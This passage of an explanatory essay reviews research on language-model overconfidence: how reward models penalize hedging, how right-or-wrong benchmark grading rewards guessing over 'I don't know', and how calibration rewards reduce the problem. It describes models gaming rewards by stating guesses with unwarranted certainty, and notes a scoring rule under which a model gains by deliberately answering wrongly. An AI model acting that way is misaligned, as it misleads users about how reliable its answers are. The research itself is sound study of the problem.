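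Across all the special instructions, 20% of answers contained a strengthener, such as "I'm confident", and 14% contained a weakener. Answers with strengtheners were wrong 47% of the time, so these phrases were a poor guide to accuracy. Answers with weakeners were wrong more often, 68% of the time, so the markers still gave some indication of which answers were right. Strengtheners appeared in only 17% of the wrong answers, and the other figures imply that weakeners appeared in about another 17%. Roughly two-thirds of the wrong answers were therefore plain statements or used in-between phrases such as "I'm fairly sure".

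The researchers also tested how people respond to this wording. They showed 25 participants hard questions about capital cities, each with just the opening of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Strengtheners barely increased reliance, but weakeners such as "I'm not sure" removed most of it. Participants relied on 89% of the openings with strengtheners, 86% of the plain ones and about 10% of those with weakeners.

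The harm from overconfident answers also continued after those answers stopped. Other participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. One group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds. They chose well 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, although every marker was accurate by then. A group that saw five needlessly hedged answers instead chose well 66% of the time at first and 98% afterwards.

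Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 to find out where the models' preference for strengtheners began. The base version and one trained on example answers used more weakeners than strengtheners. A version also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the answers, used more strengtheners. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way overall, although the smallest chat model still used more weakeners.

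This suggests that the balance changed during training on human preferences. But the GPT-3 models were commercial products and may have differed in other ways. The comparison also counted markers in answers to prompts that asked for them, so it is weak evidence about plain statements, which make up most of what users see.

### Scores that penalize doubt

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a rater chose one and rejected the other. In the usual method, the difference between two scores stands for the chance that a rater would choose A over B:

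P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, on the openings of answers about capital cities. The table compares the model's average score for each kind of opening with how often people relied on that kind.

| Opening | Average score | People relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
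| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Weakener | −1.86 | 10% |

Taken literally, these scores mean that a rater would choose a plain opening over a weakened one 99.7% of the time and over a strengthened one 96% of the time. A language model trained on such scores would learn to use plain statements rather than words like "certainly" and "undoubtedly". Explainers have the same plain tone, so this reward model gives that tone higher scores whether or not the language model was trained on content-farm text.

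The raters' own preferences were much milder. In the preference data behind the reward model, Zhou and colleagues found weakeners in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters disliked hedges but did not favor strengtheners.

The people who rejected hedged texts may have had a good reason, since a writer who hedges is more likely to be wrong. The reward model's much larger penalty for hedging could be partly due to the test, which scored unfinished answers that didn't name a city, like "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

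Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ruled out both explanations by changing only the wording of complete answers. They tested five reward models, including OpenAssistant's and some of the best available, on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. One version of each answer began "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

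An ideal reward model would score a direct right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer and finally a direct wrong one. But all five reward models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues could remove much of this penalty with a simple correction. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, did the same for direct answers, and took the difference as the direction p that represents hedging. They then subtracted that component from the activations h of every new answer:

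h′ = h − (p·h)p

After the correction, the reward models still favored direct wording on questions they had judged correctly, but favored hedged wording on those they had got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. Since such a simple correction works, the models had probably been deducting a roughly fixed amount for hedging, largely regardless of whether the doubt was justified.

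Fein and colleagues did not train any language models with these scores, so they can't show that the bias reaches a finished assistant. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did train models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They first attached confidence labels such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to identical answers. The reward models they tested consistently gave a better score to the version with the higher number, even when raters had rejected the answer.

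The researchers then trained a reward model further to score high confidence well on chosen answers and badly on rejected ones. Language models trained with this corrected reward model stated better-calibrated confidence than those trained on the same prompts with the original. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) 6.4 points lower than after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Because only the reward model differed between the runs, the original reward model's bias must cause some of the overconfidence.

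Another of their methods leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of an answer without its confidence number, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 2 points above average, stating 90% confidence adds 1.6 points and stating 10% subtracts 1.6. For an answer 2 points below average, these adjustments are reversed.

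Both methods teach a model to be confident when raters are likely to approve, without checking whether the answer is true. A fluent falsehood that raters liked would therefore still earn a reward for confidence. Leng and colleagues measured the confidence scores that the model gave on request, but didn't test whether its ordinary prose became more hesitant.

### Newer models before and after

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a change in the same direction in six newer pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They report that the average ECE of the models' probabilities for the option letters rose by 13.1 percentage points with tuning. It rose by 15.8 points, to more than triple its original value, when the tuned models also used the chat format.

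The damage varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.057 to 0.109, and Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.421. Within each of the three model families, the larger model was better calibrated after tuning. The gap may be even narrower in today's largest models, but outsiders can't easily check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

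Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. They showed each model a question and an answer, placing the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. On average, the models' confidence in answers in the assistant's turn was 18 points higher when they stated it as a percentage and 27 points higher when they stated it in words. Llama 3.1 70B showed much smaller differences, of 1.5 and 2.5 points.

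The question and answer were the same in both cases, so missing knowledge can't explain this gap. It may arise because assistants in example dialogues rarely doubt what they have just said. Putting the answer in the user's turn before asking about confidence reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

These pairs don't show which part of post-training caused the harm. The studies that separated its stages reached different results on how much harm training on example answers does.

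### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks lead models to keep guessing. They begin by proving that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none.

The proof uses a model that writes answers to judge whether answers are valid. For each person's birthday, for example, one date is right and 364 are wrong. The proof labels a date "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/364 and "invalid" otherwise. Let m be the share of true birthdays in the text that this rule labels invalid, and f the share of wrong dates that it labels valid.

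Every wrong date labeled valid has a probability above 1/364, so together these dates take up at least a share f of the model's answers. A calibrated model also produces dates labeled invalid as often as they appear in the text, which is a share m of the time. At most 1/364 of its answers can be true birthdays from that group, because there is only one per person and each has a probability of 1/364 or less. The rest are wrong, so

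error rate ≥ m + f − 1/364

If the rule mislabels 30% of true birthdays and 10% of wrong dates, the model must be wrong at least 39.7% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of true and false dates, the rule would be wrong 20% of the time, so the model is wrong about twice as often when writing answers as when judging them. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general bound, which adds a term for imperfect calibration.

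They also point out that post-training reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training might therefore correct a content farm's advice about bread if the mistake is well known, but still leave the model stating guesses about obscure subjects in the same authoritative tone.

The proof allows for a finished assistant that doesn't guess. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, though it would predict web text poorly. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the guessing that survives post-training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up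 facts.

They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, with 1 point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a deduction of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table gives this score, compared with zero for "I don't know".

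| Chance of being right | No deduction | t = 0.5 (deduct 1) | t = 0.75 (deduct 3) | t = 0.9 (deduct 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives a deduction of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. With a deduction of 2, a model should answer whenever it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.)

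If wrong answers lose no points, answering scores higher than abstaining in every row. Stating the threshold in the question matters because the best policy depends on the deduction, and a model can't adapt to a number it hasn't been given.

This is an argument about incentives rather than an experiment, and benchmarks affect a model only indirectly. The argument applies much more directly when developers train a model on checkable questions and reward only correct answers.

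### Evidence for the influence of pretraining

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) present the best experimental case that pretraining determines some of a finished model's habits. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of example instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each model on each collection three times with different random seeds, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number in a question.

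Each trained model got a list of 32 scores, which the researchers treated as a point in space. They then asked whether models lay closer together if they shared a base model or if they shared instruction data. The silhouette score summarizes this. If a is a model's average distance from others in its own group and b its average distance from the other group, the score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

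averaged over all the models. It approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is near 0 when groups overlap.

Grouping by base model gave a score of 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but 0.104 is still low. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

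None of the 32 biases on the list is about confident tone. The list includes a "certainty effect", but this is a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average, such as taking $450 rather than an even chance of $1,000. A model could make that choice every time and still hedge every sentence it writes.

The experiment also leaves out training on human preferences, which Zhou and colleagues blame for overconfidence. In their tests, the GPT-3 model whose only post-training was on example answers still used more weakeners than strengtheners, as its base model did. The two findings are compatible, because preference training may change many habits that training on example answers leaves in place. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, so even the effect of pretraining can't be attributed to the text alone.

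Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) provide a different kind of counter-evidence in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They found that chatbots trained on human feedback could often state a confidence that was more accurate than their answer probabilities. Companies didn't reveal those probabilities for most of the chatbots, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers to each question. They then compared the estimates with the percentage confidence that the model stated with its answer.

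For GPT-4, the expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia was 0.078 for sampling confidence and 0.024 for stated confidence. For ChatGPT it was 0.140 and 0.068. Stated confidence had a less consistent advantage elsewhere. Claude 1's stated confidence was worse than its sampling confidence on science questions. Llama 2 70B's stated confidence had a lower ECE on trivia than its sampling confidence, but was less useful for picking out the answers most likely to be right.

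Asking for several guesses with a probability for each often improved calibration. On science questions, the expected calibration error of ChatGPT's stated confidence fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. Considering alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people.

Preference training does not destroy all of a model's information about its own uncertainty. A model can report that uncertainty when asked, even if its ordinary answers leave it out, which suggests that the problem is partly in how models express themselves. Tian and colleagues didn't compare the stated confidence of the chatbots they tested with that of the base models, so their results don't show whether post-training improved or damaged it. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training and found that, on common-sense questions, the earlier versions stated a wide range of confidence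 levels, while the later versions' stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found much worse stated confidence, probably in part because their test had an unusual design. Tian and colleagues mostly asked for confidence in the model's best guess, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

The models' stated confidence was far less reliable on questions that many people get wrong in the same way. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.350 and ChatGPT's was 0.389, several times their levels on trivia. A false claim copied across many web pages would do the most harm on questions like these. But TruthfulQA's questions are deliberately misleading, so its results exaggerate how often the problem arises in normal use.

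### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If rewards help cause overconfidence, different rewards should reduce it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, to reason through a question, answer it and state its confidence q as a number from 0 to 1. The reward was

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100% confidence, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60%, its expected reward is 0.6 − (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) = 0.36, the highest it can get with that answer.

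A model that states its true chance p of being right scores p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other ways of scoring confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, a model can score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose, because a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores about −0.19 on average.

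The researchers trained one model with this reward and another with a reward for correctness alone. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several supplied paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested the models on more of these questions and on six other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
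|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

After training for correctness, the model's apparent improvement in calibration on HotpotQA came only from higher accuracy. It was wrong 37% of the time and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, as you would expect from a model that says it is 100% sure of everything. On the other datasets, it was wrong 46% of the time and its ECE was 0.46. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

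This training used no human raters. A reward that did not depend on confidence was enough to leave the model certain about everything, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. The calibration reward removed nearly all of the calibration error on familiar questions and more than half on unfamiliar ones, with almost no loss of accuracy.

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) object that confidence numbers learned this way can be unstable. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, the model could state quite different confidence for answers with the same meaning. Their method trains sampling confidence instead. The model answers each question eight times, and each answer gets a calibration reward in addition to the reward for correctness. The calibration reward is the share of the other seven answers that agree with it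 if it is right, or the share that disagree if it is wrong.

Suppose five of the eight answers are right and the other three name the same wrong city. Each right answer matches four of the other seven and gets a reward of 0.57. Each wrong answer differs from five of the other seven and gets 0.71, but it would have gotten 1 if the three wrong answers had named different cities. The reward therefore discourages the model from repeating the same mistake, as it might if it had learned a false claim from many similar web pages.

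This method reduced Llama's average expected calibration error across four sets of questions from 0.17 to 0.11, and Qwen's from 0.26 to 0.11. Rewarding correctness alone left both almost unchanged, whereas Damani and colleagues found that it made stated confidence less reliable on unfamiliar questions. The improvement helps a program that samples many answers and can withhold the doubtful ones, but someone who asks once still gets a single answer, which can be as unhedged as before.

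A little training can remove a habit whatever its source, so the success of calibration rewards doesn't show where overconfidence came from. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the base model's stated confidence was already far too high before any reward, so post-training can't be the only cause. But training on 20,000 questions was enough to correct most of the problem on similar questions, so whatever the model learned in pretraining about stating confidence was not hard to change. A developer who removed every content farm from the training text and kept the usual rewards would probably still get an assistant that sounds too sure.

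These rewards need an answer key, which is easy to find for trivia and mathematics but not for much of the household advice on eHow. If someone compiled a key from web pages that mostly recommend storing bread in the refrigerator, the reward would teach a model to be confident in that mistake.
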